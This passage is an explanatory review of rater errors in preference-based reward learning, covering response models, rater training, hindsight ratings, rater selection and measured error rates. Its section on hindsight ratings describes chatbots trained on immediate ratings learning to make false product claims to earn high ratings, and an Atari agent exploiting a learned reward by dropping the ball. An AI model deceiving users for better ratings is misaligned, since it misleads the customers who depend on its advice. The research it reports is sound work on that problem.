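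Raters may also skip a question because they don't know what to judge by. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked three groups about the same 500 pairs of driving clips. Raters with no special training answered "can't tell" 27 times, while those trained to use a specific rule did so 3 or 9 times, depending on the rule.

Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" add more thresholds to the same model. Suppose the rater says "much better" when one impression is stronger by more than 2, and "slightly better" otherwise. With a true gap of 2 and β = 1, the rater prefers the wrong clip 12% of the time but calls it "much better" only 2% of the time, so the program can give more weight to the strong answers. In the speed-or-smoothness example, an ungraded answer favours one explanation over the other by 7 to 1, compared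 with 28 to 1 for "much better" and about 4 to 1 for "slightly better".

The table compares the three formats for that pair, assuming that the program knows the thresholds.

| Answers on offer | Wrong clip preferred | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| A, B or about equal | 5% | 0.52 bits |
| Slightly or much better, either way | 12% (2% "much better") | 0.53 bits |

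The gains are modest, at 10% to 12% more information, and depend on people using the scale consistently. One person may say "slightly" where another would say "much", so the program may have to learn thresholds for each rater. Dandekar and colleagues kept only the most confident answers, which avoids modelling the middle of the scale but discards the weaker answers.

Response time can indicate the strength of a preference without asking for it. Under the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, evidence for one option builds up unsteadily until it reaches a threshold. A larger reward gap makes it build faster. The model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry, and it also predicts the average time:

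average time = (time for a tie) · tanh(β·gap/2) / (β·gap/2)

If a rater takes 4 seconds on a tie and β = 1, they take about 3 seconds when the gap is 2, 1.6 when it is 5 and 0.8 when it is 10. The last two gaps are hard to tell apart from choices alone, since the rater picks the better clip more than 99% of the time in both, but the response time halves. Time is therefore most useful on easy pairs, where choices give little information about the size of the gap. The program uses it by multiplying the probability of each answer by the probability density of its response time.

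Response time is also a noisy signal of how hard a choice is, because it includes the time raters spend watching the clips. With text, long answers take longer to read even when the choice is easy, so a program that treated every slow response as a close call would mistake easy choices between long answers for close ones.

### Training the rater and rewording the question

Another option is to change how raters judge, so that their answers fit the response model the program already uses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery-van task from the study of the regret model, in which participants learn the true reward in advance. They tried to get people to judge clips by either total reward or regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions. They aimed to change how people turned their values into answers, without changing the values themselves.

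In one experiment, the screen displayed each clip's total reward or regret. Calculating these requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment only tests whether people can be influenced at all. In another, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of these quantities, had them practise with feedback, and then asked which clip had the higher score. In a variant, participants received the same training but were tested on a new spaceship game with different rewards. The mildest intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

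The table shows how often people's answers matched those of an error-free rater who follows the target model.

| Intervention | People per group | Total reward: control | Total reward: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
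| New question only | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity and training them in the same game both had clear effects. Rewording the question moved people about 10 percentage points towards total reward but did not detectably move them towards regret, where there was less room for improvement because people already tended to judge by regret without being told to. Training in regret also did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since this group found it harder to focus and felt less able to calculate its quantity than the group trained in total reward did.

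Some caution is warranted because the groups were small. The significance tests treat hundreds of answers as separate observations, although in most experiments they came from only 9 or 10 people per group. The researchers also replaced participants who failed checks of attention and understanding. In the same-game training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the final groups may have differed in more than their training.

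Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always produce a better reward. Training people in regret led the program to learn near-optimal driving more often than it did from the control group's answers. Training people in total reward led it to do so less often than the control group's answers did, even though the trained group's answers fitted its response model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness described earlier, that comparisons of total reward can leave a constant in every step's reward undetermined. Teaching people to follow a response model is useful only if their answers then contain the information the program needs.

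### Showing the consequences before asking

Training and clearer questions can't help raters who lack the facts. Someone who asks a shopping chatbot for advice may be pleased with a confident recommendation and discover only later that the product is unsuitable. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating what happens after the conversation and showing raters the result before asking for a rating.

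They describe the problem as one of foresight. A rater who judges the conversation immediately has to guess its consequences, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1 while buying the cheapest suitable one is worth 1. If the chatbot falsely says that an unsuitable television has 8K resolution, the customer may expect a value of 1 and give a high rating. Training on that rating rewards the false claim. With hindsight, the customer rates the conversation after learning that the television lacks 8K resolution, so the claim no longer improves the rating.

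The simulation can be imperfect, but it must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Random errors in the simulated outcomes make the ratings noisier but do not give the chatbot a reason to mislead people. If the simulator treated the chatbot's claims as true, the chatbot would again have an incentive to mislead.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. For each task, they collected 10,000 training comparisons from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model that simulated both the customer and the outcomes. When training used immediate ratings, the shopping chatbot's satisfaction scores rose, but the true value of customers' decisions fell below zero. Both rose when training used hindsight ratings.

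They then tested two finished shopping chatbots on 200 people, 100 per chatbot. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and all participants rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
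|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots differ by about 0.8 standard deviations in both the later rating and true value, which is a large difference. Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots (first row), so their immediate ratings could not have shown which gave better advice. More raters would not have helped, because the information they needed was not on the screen.

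However, no chatbot in the study learned from real people's hindsight ratings, because a language model produced the training comparisons. Non-buyers also received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, that person would never find out, and the hindsight rating would not penalise the chatbot. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences unfold over many stages.

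### Choosing whom to ask

Raters differ in skill and cost, so a program can also reduce errors by choosing who answers each question. Freedman and colleagues have studied this problem, which they call active teacher selection. The information-gain formula illustrates this choice. Suppose the program is again unsure which of two clips the rater prefers, and can ask either a skilled rater with β = 2 or a less skilled one with β = 0.5.

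| Reward gap, in either direction | Skilled rater | Less skilled rater | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.028 bits | 0.0018 bits | 16 |
| 2 | 0.87 bits | 0.16 bits | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.00 bits | 0.94 bits | 1.06 |

If the skilled rater costs five times as much, the program should use that rater for the two closer pairs and the cheaper rater for the easiest pair. The skilled rater's advantage is greatest on close pairs, where the information in an answer grows with the square of β.

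A less accurate rater is sometimes the better choice. Suppose we know that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 2 or 5. A skilled rater would pick A at least 98% of the time in both cases, so one answer provides 0.009 bits. A less skilled one would pick A 73% of the time if the gap is 2 and 92% if it is 5, so one answer provides 0.049 bits, more than five times as much. This holds only if the rater's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. Errors from pressing the wrong key would provide no information about the gap.

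The program also needs an estimate of each rater's reliability. If raters judge some of the same pairs, it can estimate the ratios between their β values, but repeated questions cost money. A comprehension test is a cheaper filter, though it can exclude many people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 participants from their question-wording experiment. Filtering raters by their agreement with others could, as described earlier, treat a minority's preferences as poor skill.

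### What easier questions can miss

A program that favors easy questions may never learn about close cases. Often this does little harm, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal clips loses little reward. But a close case can reveal an important trade-off. Suppose the penalty for a stumble is somewhere between 0 and 10 points, and the program asks a rater to compare a clean walk with one that includes a stumble but earns 5 more points for speed. If the true penalty is about 5 points, the rater will find this question hard, yet the answer helps to determine how much extra speed makes up for a stumble.

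Choosing questions by information gain doesn't avoid hard ones altogether. Suppose the program asks a rater to compare one stumble with 5 points of extra speed. If a stumble could cost either 1 or 9 points, the question provides 0.87 bits, because the rater should have a clear preference in both cases. Once answers to easy questions have narrowed the cost to 4.5 or 5.5, the same question is hard and provides only 0.044 bits, so the program needs about 20 times as many answers to gain the same amount of information. Comparing ten stumbles with 50 points of extra speed would raise the gap from 0.5 to 5 points and the gain to 0.94 bits, provided that the rater can keep track of ten stumbles.

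Problems are more likely if designers put extra weight on ease. Bıyık and colleagues suggest weighting the second term of the formula as a possible extension. With a weight of 2, the useful comparison between a fast walk and a smooth one scores 1 − 2 × 0.53, or about −0.05. A comparison in which one clip is known to be better by 10 points scores almost zero, and so ranks higher. The program would then ask questions whose answers it can already predict.

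Raters can also get easy questions wrong. The second term measures the hesitation that the response model predicts, so it misses confident misjudgements. For example, the program may rate a pair with a hidden stumble as easy, and the rater may find it easy too. Real people made similar errors in the shopping study, giving a misleading chatbot good ratings until they learned the outcome. Better information would have prevented those errors, but easier questions would not.

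Interventions that shape answers may also override a real preference. In the same-game training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked how often participants agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for total reward. Many people in the total-reward group were apparently following instructions that did not match their own judgement. The researchers could detect this by asking, and they could measure the effect on the learned reward because they knew the true one. In most applications, nobody knows the true reward, and a rise in agreement with the response model would look like an improvement.

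A small change of wording can have unexpected effects. In a further experiment, the delivery van could enter tunnels that led to random places, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge outcomes. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly moved people towards judging decisions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that these effects could be useful if researchers deliberately asked the question in more than one way. In the earlier lottery example, answers to a question about outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, and answers to a question about decisions would show that buying a ticket is a mistake. The program can learn more from answers to both questions than from answers to one, as long as each answer is labeled with the question the rater was answering.

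## What real people's wrong answers look like

Researchers can average errors out, delete them, model them or prevent them. The best choice depends largely on whether real errors are rare and random or frequent and patterned. Researchers have studied human answers about simulated robots, video games and text, but first had to decide which answers to call wrong.

### Wrong by what standard?

Suppose a rater prefers a slow, smooth walk to a fast, jerky one. That answer is wrong by the simulator's built-in reward if the reward favors speed, and wrong by majority vote if 60 of 100 raters prefer the fast walk. An expert could judge it right or wrong. If the rater picks the smooth walk again a week later, the answer passes a test of consistency.

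A built-in reward determines an exact answer for every pair, but it is only an engineer's attempt to describe the task. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated robots, the walking reward gives full credit for any speed above a threshold, so an agent that runs can score as well as one that walks.

A majority vote removes individual slips but keeps any mistake that most raters share, such as missing a hidden stumble. It also conceals how close the vote was. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that training methods usually treat a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote.

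For language models, the experts are often the designers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time were unlikely to be hired. The raters' high agreement with the designers is therefore partly a result of hiring, and is weak evidence of how often people in general make mistakes.

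Asking a rater the same question twice can reveal errors without an outside authority to judge the answers, but it misses any mistake the rater repeats and counts a sincere change of mind as an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on context, to responses with no preference behind them. A rater with no preference may answer differently the second time, though neither answer is wrong.

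Errors in the answers used as the standard also distort a rater's measured error rate. If the rater and the standard are each wrong on 10% of pairs, the measured rate is 18% when their errors are independent and zero when they make the same mistakes.

### Fifty raters for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of human answers with a built-in reward, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips per task. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say they could not tell. The researchers took the majority choice as the crowd's answer and discarded pairs on which most people could not tell. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. A synthetic rater judged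 the same pairs by always preferring the clip with the higher built-in reward.

In the first round, the robot had not yet learned anything about the three tasks, so the researchers could use the same clips for all of them. The table shows how often the crowd's answers matched the synthetic ones, and how agents scored after training on each set of answers for 20,000 steps. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the built-in reward.

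| Task | Crowd matched synthetic rater | Agent's score, crowd answers | Agent's score, synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Judged by the built-in reward, the crowd was wrong on 25% to 42% of pairs. Independent mistakes cannot explain this, because even if each rater picked the better clip only 70% of the time, a majority of 50 raters would pick it more than 99% of the time.

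Many of the mismatches were ties. The synthetic rater never declared ties, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. Early clips mostly show unstructured movement, such as robots flailing on the ground, and it is hard to call people wrong for seeing no difference between two of them. The agents trained on the crowd's answers did better on the built-in reward, which also suggests that many of these "errors" were harmless. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the better performance to the ties, which kept the reward model from learning strong preferences between clips when neither was much better.

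In the first round, the error rate also depended on the instructions, as well as on the rater and the clips. All three tasks used the same clips, but the match fell from 75% to 58% when the instructions asked about running instead of walking.

Raters agreed more as the robot improved. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. With two equally popular answers, those values would mean two randomly chosen raters agreed 55% of the time at first and about 73% at the end. Even in the first round, kappa was around 0.5 on roughly 30 of the 200 pairs. Ties became rarer during training, but on walking and running they became more common again after about 110,000 steps, perhaps because both clips often showed a competent robot.

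Raters agreed with each other most on the standing task in the later rounds, but over training as a whole, their answers matched the built-in reward least on that task. On walking, the match fell in the last two rounds. If raters' errors were independent, stronger agreement should bring their answers closer to the correct ones, so these results suggest that people shared a standard that differed from the engineer's. The agent that learned to "walk" from the crowd's answers ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground, so the raters either didn't notice or didn't mind.

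Agents trained on the two kinds of answers performed almost identically until the last round of questions, after 190,000 steps. From then until training ended at 500,000 steps, those trained on crowd answers scored lower than those trained on synthetic answers: 0.61 against 0.96 on standing, 0.80 against 0.91 on walking, and 0.53 against 0.60 on running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to guide a robot that is already close to the goal. That fits walking and running, where ties returned, but it fits standing less well, because the gap there was largest even though raters mostly agreed. Raters may have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the one behind the synthetic answers, which could explain both their agreement and the large gap.

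They also tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs people agree on. Using first-round answers, they trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. On walking, these agents scored 0.56, 0.49 and 0.87 respectively. Random selection also scored highest on standing, but the highest-agreement pairs did slightly better on running. Disagreement is therefore a poor guide to which answers to delete, since the reward model can also learn from close votes which clips are about equally good.

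### Slips and different goals in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) come closer to separating slips from disagreement. They trained agents to imitate an expert player in nine games, then improved them with up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Some agents learned from contractors' answers and others from synthetic answers based on the game score. The contractors' answers worked better than the synthetic ones in Beamrider, about as well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

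An agent trained on human answers can do badly because the reward model fits the answers poorly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the rater makes slips, or the rater wants something other than a high score. Ibarz and colleagues largely ruled out a poor fit, since the same kind of reward model usually matched the game score well when it learned from synthetic answers. They added random mistakes to the synthetic answers to isolate the effect of slips.

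People reportedly made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. Random mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games, so they probably don't fully explain the poor results in Pong and Breakout. The learned rewards suggest another cause. In both games, the human rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The learned reward for hits was so high that the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. A rater who rewards hits is trying to teach a beginner, and the answers are mistakes only if we treat them as judgments of the score.

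Both problems occurred in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with few chances to score. The rater penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Random mistakes also did much more damage in this game, because most pairs show no points in either clip and so few answers reveal anything about the score. If 5% of the 6,800 pairs include some points and the rater judges all of these correctly, that gives 340 useful answers. Wrongly preferring one clip in 5% of the remaining pairs, which should all be ties, adds 323 false preferences. That is almost as many as the useful answers, though the same error rate can be harmless in another task.

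People also missed small differences. In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by jumping on them, the reward model trained on human answers did not distinguish clips with one new tile from clips with two. Over longer stretches of play, its rewards still matched the score well. Bradley-Terry predicts this kind of error, where the two options differ little in reward.

The measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% correspond to lapse rates of 10% to 20%, so the usual assumption of 10%, used in 2017 and again by Ibarz and colleagues, is at the low end. If the researchers counted mistakes by comparing answers with the game score, some of those mistakes may have been deliberate choices. The human results also come from a single run per game.

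### When most answers contradict the reward

The highest error rates come from Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined two existing data sets of human answers about clips of the hand turning a pen, and called the answers "exceptionally noisy". In one data set, 60% of the answers contradicted the built-in reward, and in the other 55% did.

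"Noise" is a poor description of a 60% error rate, because random guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time. Unless the excess is a sampling accident, something pushed people towards the clip with the lower reward. They may have misread the instructions or the display, someone may have reversed the labels when storing them, or the raters may have judged by a different standard. If the built-in reward is given at every step for holding the pen near the target angle, a clip that begins with the pen almost in place can score higher than one in which the hand skilfully turns it from a bad position. A person may well prefer the second clip because, as in the regret model, they are judging how well the hand acted in the situation it was in.

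The scores of agents trained on these answers are some evidence that people were judging by a different standard rather than making random errors. Measured by the task's own reward, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the data set with 60% contradictions and 89 on the other. A rival method, DPPO, scored 76 and 75. In a separate test on a simulated four-legged robot, both methods did much worse once about half of the answers were random errors. If the Adroit contradictions were also random, we would expect both methods to do badly there too.

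Good scores don't prove that the answers were informative. On the pen tasks, Yang and colleagues also trained their agent to imitate the recorded behaviour, so it may have learned to turn the pen partly from the recordings. Another method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4 using the same answers. To find out whether the answers were informative, someone would have to ask the raters why they made their choices, or show them pairs that start from the same position.

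### Flagged labels in public data sets

Text has no built-in reward, so researchers often use a program to look for suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues did this with five public data sets before testing SelectiveRM, their method for leaving false records out of training.

| Data set | Source of the labels | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
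| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The program, Cleanlab, uses a method called confident learning. In outline, it splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no record affects its own prediction. It then calculates a threshold for each label. The threshold for "good" is the average probability of "good" that the model assigns to records marked good. If that average is 0.7 and the model gives a record marked "bad" a 0.75 probability of being good, Cleanlab flags the record. These thresholds adjust for a model that is generally overconfident or underconfident.

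A flag therefore means that a model trained on similar labels assigned the label a low probability. The rater may have made a mistake, but the model may also have processed the text incorrectly, or the rater may have an unusual but sincere preference.

The two highest figures probably have another cause. HH-RLHF records which of two responses a person preferred, whereas Pan and colleagues score single responses. The HH-RLHF training set has 160,800 comparisons, exactly half the number of records in the table, which suggests that each comparison became one "good" record and one "bad" one. But a poor response would then be labelled "good" if its rival was worse, and a good response could likewise be labelled "bad". If we draw pairs of responses at random and a perfect rater always picks the better one, a quarter of the labels will still conflict with those of a model that sorts single responses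 into above and below average. That share approaches half when quality varies mainly between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt.

SHP raises the same problem, and its labels come from votes on Reddit comments, so voters may never have compared the two comments side by side. The table does not show that nearly half of SHP's preferences are wrong.

A low share of flagged labels doesn't show that the labels are correct, either. If raters consistently prefer confident but false answers, the model learns to predict this preference, and Cleanlab doesn't flag the labels. Pan and colleagues treat the three least-flagged data sets as reliable enough to use as the truth in their experiments. But on HelpSteer, after they reversed 5% of the training labels, their reward model explained only 38% of the variation in the untouched test labels. The test labels may contain errors that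 Cleanlab missed, or helpfulness may be hard to predict.

### How often raters agree with each other and with themselves

Agreement rates avoid the need for a true answer, and under simple assumptions they can be converted into error rates. If each of two answers independently matches the correct one with probability q, the answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², because they are either both right or both wrong. Solving for q gives

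q = (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

*TaP* (2025) reports that human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of language-model responses, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses on how a chatbot used what it remembered about a user, then repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

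| Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, earlier work | 60–75% | 28–15% |
| Different raters, *TaP* | about 80% | about 11% |
| Same rater after three days | 68.0% | 20% |
| Same rater, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 15% |
| Same rater, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because both studies allowed ties and the formula doesn't. It also misses any error that two raters share or that one rater repeats, and it counts differences in taste between raters as errors.

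People in the memory study disagreed with themselves more often than people in *TaP* disagreed with one another. This is probably because the responses they compared differed more subtly, not because they were more careless. If so, the choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of people. Consistency also fell between "much better" and "slightly better" answers, as Bradley-Terry predicts, which supports this explanation. However, it fell from 34 of 46 answers to 17 of 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* nevertheless treats the weaker preferences as too inconsistent for testing models and keeps only the stronger ones.

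People can be much more consistent when they repeat judgements that are not about preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, apparently for similarity, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. This suggests that people can read two texts carefully and consistently, and that some of the instability in preferences comes from having to decide which qualities matter.

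Clearer instructions can remove some of the disagreement. When expert raters for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, were told to concentrate on major errors and omissions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or administrative errors, and as signal if it comes from people's beliefs and experience. On that definition, much of the 12-point improvement was a reduction in noise, although raters who cared about minor flaws may also have learned to ignore them, which would be a loss of signal.

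*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly removes logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences in judgement as information about how uncertain the reward is. Such a rule can catch a rater who contradicts another label, but it cannot tell whether a single answer about a pair is an error or a difference in judgement, and many data sets contain only one answer per pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences remained ill-defined or far from universal even when raters followed a structured protocol.

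### How many errors, on which pairs, in which direction

The best estimate for plain slips is the 5% to 10% from Atari. Higher figures, up to the 60% in Adroit, mix slips with ties, differences in taste and flaws in the standard used to judge the answers. A designer who sets a flip rate of 40% because 40% of answers contradict a formula is therefore probably treating other kinds of disagreement as slips. An error rate near 20% is plausible for subtle comparisons of text, but that estimate comes from only ten people.

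The evidence that errors depend on the pair is much stronger. Agreement among the 50 raters varied widely from pair to pair, people missed small differences in Q*bert, and match rates for the same clips changed with the instructions. This counts against methods that assume a single flip rate for a whole data set. The Bradley-Terry model captures the extra errors on close pairs, but it leaves out the effect of the instructions.

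In at least some tasks, people's errors also lean consistently in one direction. Raters rewarded ball hits in Pong and punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, and those who judged standing robots agreed with one another more than with the built-in reward. These raters may have wanted something different from what the designers wanted, so their answers don't prove that people misjudge their own goals. The delivery-van experiments provide stronger evidence of misjudgment because participants had learned the true reward in advance. Without further guidance, their answers still often differed from those of an error-free judge, whether that judge assessed total reward or the quality of decisions. People who know the reward can therefore still answer in ways that the standard model does not predict. Nobody has yet measured what share of wrong answers in a large preference data set comes from such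 consistent errors, because that would require raters with a known reward who judge the same pairs more than once.

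## How much a wrong response model distorts the learned reward

No response model describes real raters exactly, but a rough model is good enough if small errors in it cause only small errors in the learned reward. Most research on whether this holds concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward from a person's demonstrations of the task. The results need some adjustment before they apply to comparisons. For comparisons, the simplest modeling error is to overlook reversed answers, and we can calculate its effect exactly.

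### Ignoring reversed answers

Suppose clip A's total reward is 2.94 higher than clip B's, and B's is 2.94 higher than C's. The rater has β = 1, but one record in five is the reverse of what the rater meant, so ε = 0.2. The program fits the plain Bradley-Terry model, which has no term for reversals. With unlimited answers about each pair, it would learn these gaps:

| Pair | True gap | Rater prefers the better clip | Record favours the better clip | Learned gap |
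|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.94 | 95.0% | 77.0% | 1.21 |
| B and C | 2.94 | 95.0% | 77.0% | 1.21 |
| A and C | 5.88 | 99.7% | 79.8% | 1.38 |

As with the 5% slips earlier, the order of the rewards is preserved, but the gaps between them are inconsistent. The two steps from A to C total 2.42, while the direct comparison gives 1.38. If the program is trained on each pair equally often, it learns a gap of 0.90 for each step and 1.80 for the whole distance. It then predicts that A beats B 71% of the time and A beats C 86% of the time, while the recorded rates are 77% and 80%.

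The learned reward also depends on which pairs of clips people compare. A's learned reward is 2.42 higher than C's if people compare only neighbouring clips, but about 1.38 higher if almost all the comparisons are between A and C. With the right response model and unlimited answers, the choice of pairs would make no difference in this example.

Shrunken gaps can change what an agent does. Suppose A beats B by 8 instead, and an agent can either take B for certain or accept a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. If C is worth 0, B is worth 2.94 and the gamble is worth 0.4 × 10.94, or 4.38. From answers about neighbouring clips, the program learns values of 1.21 for B and 2.59 for A, which makes the gamble worth 1.04. The agent therefore takes B, which gives 1.4 points less than the gamble on average. A loss function that corrects for flips would prevent this mistake if ε were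 known.

A uniform flip rate preserves the order of the learned rewards, but errors that vary from pair to pair may change it, even when most answers about every pair are right. Suppose that three written responses have true rewards of 2.2 (A), 2 (B) and 0 (C), and that A is so long that raters skim it and answer at random half the time. B beats C in 88% of answers, A beats C in 70%, and A beats B in 52%. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, B wins more comparisons than A, and the fitted model ranks B first.

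According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), differences in attention can make Bradley-Terry recover misleading rankings, and comparisons alone generally can't distinguish a rater's reward from the rater's attention and default tendencies. A close vote may mean that the options were hard to evaluate rather than that people were indifferent between them.

Xing also looked for signs of such distortions in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the responses of two language models. Under any single reward, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C must equal the gap from A to C. In the flip example, the two sides differ by 1.04. Xing found such mismatches in the Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise. This is good evidence that Bradley-Terry does not fit the votes exactly, but it doesn't show why, since inattention, a constant flip rate, or a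 mixture of voters with different tastes could each produce the mismatch.

A program could avoid assuming the logistic curve. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) develops a method for an unknown curve linking reward gaps to answers, because the loss of performance from wrongly assuming Bradley-Terry "could be non-negligible". But weaker assumptions usually require more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, claims that with n options, any departure from Bradley-Terry raises the number of comparisons needed from the order of n·log n to the order of n²/γ², ignoring some other factors. Here γ is the largest difference between the true probability of an answer and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model's prediction. With 500 options and a γ of 0.08, n²/γ² is about 39 million.

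That figure seems to reflect how much data it takes to measure every pair separately, precisely enough to detect the departure from Bradley-Terry. The formula grows as γ shrinks, while the harm done by the wrong model should shrink, so it can't measure that harm or show that Bradley-Terry is useless when it is slightly wrong. That much data is unnecessary if errors of size γ in the predictions are acceptable.

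### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether we can bound the error in the learned reward if we know how wrong the human model is. They study learning from demonstrations, where the program assumes a model of how a person with a given reward would act, then chooses the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward's error as the squared distance between the learned parameters and the true ones.

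When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a small error in the response model can produce a large error in the learned reward. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every action in the data is the one that the person was most likely to take.

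In one example, a person chooses a single number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. Under the assumed model, a choice of 0.9 suggests that θ is high. But suppose the real person follows the model except when θ is below 0.001, when numbers in a tiny interval around 0.9 become a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If that interval is a trillionth wide, the person even then chooses a number in it only about 0.1% of the time, and the divergence from the model is only about 0.02. Yet a choice of 0.9 is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001.

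Nobody behaves like this, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The example works only because the person's oddity coincides exactly with the action in the data. They therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if a growing reward for speed has made someone less likely to take the slow road, a further increase must not make them more likely to take it again. If both the person and the assumed model meet this condition, then

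average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence between person and model

The average on the right covers only the situations that the person encounters under the true reward. Halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward, so better models of people should make the learned reward more accurate. This bound is the best theoretical argument that a roughly right model is enough.

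The bound is more useful for its shape than for its size. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the divergence for a person who undervalues future reward:

divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this allows a divergence of up to 900, which rules out almost nothing. A similar formula covers people who misjudge the effects of their actions.

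The experimental results were more reassuring. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal whose value the learner had to infer. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally as the model diverged from the person's actual behavior. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, when the simulated player misjudged the engines or was still learning.

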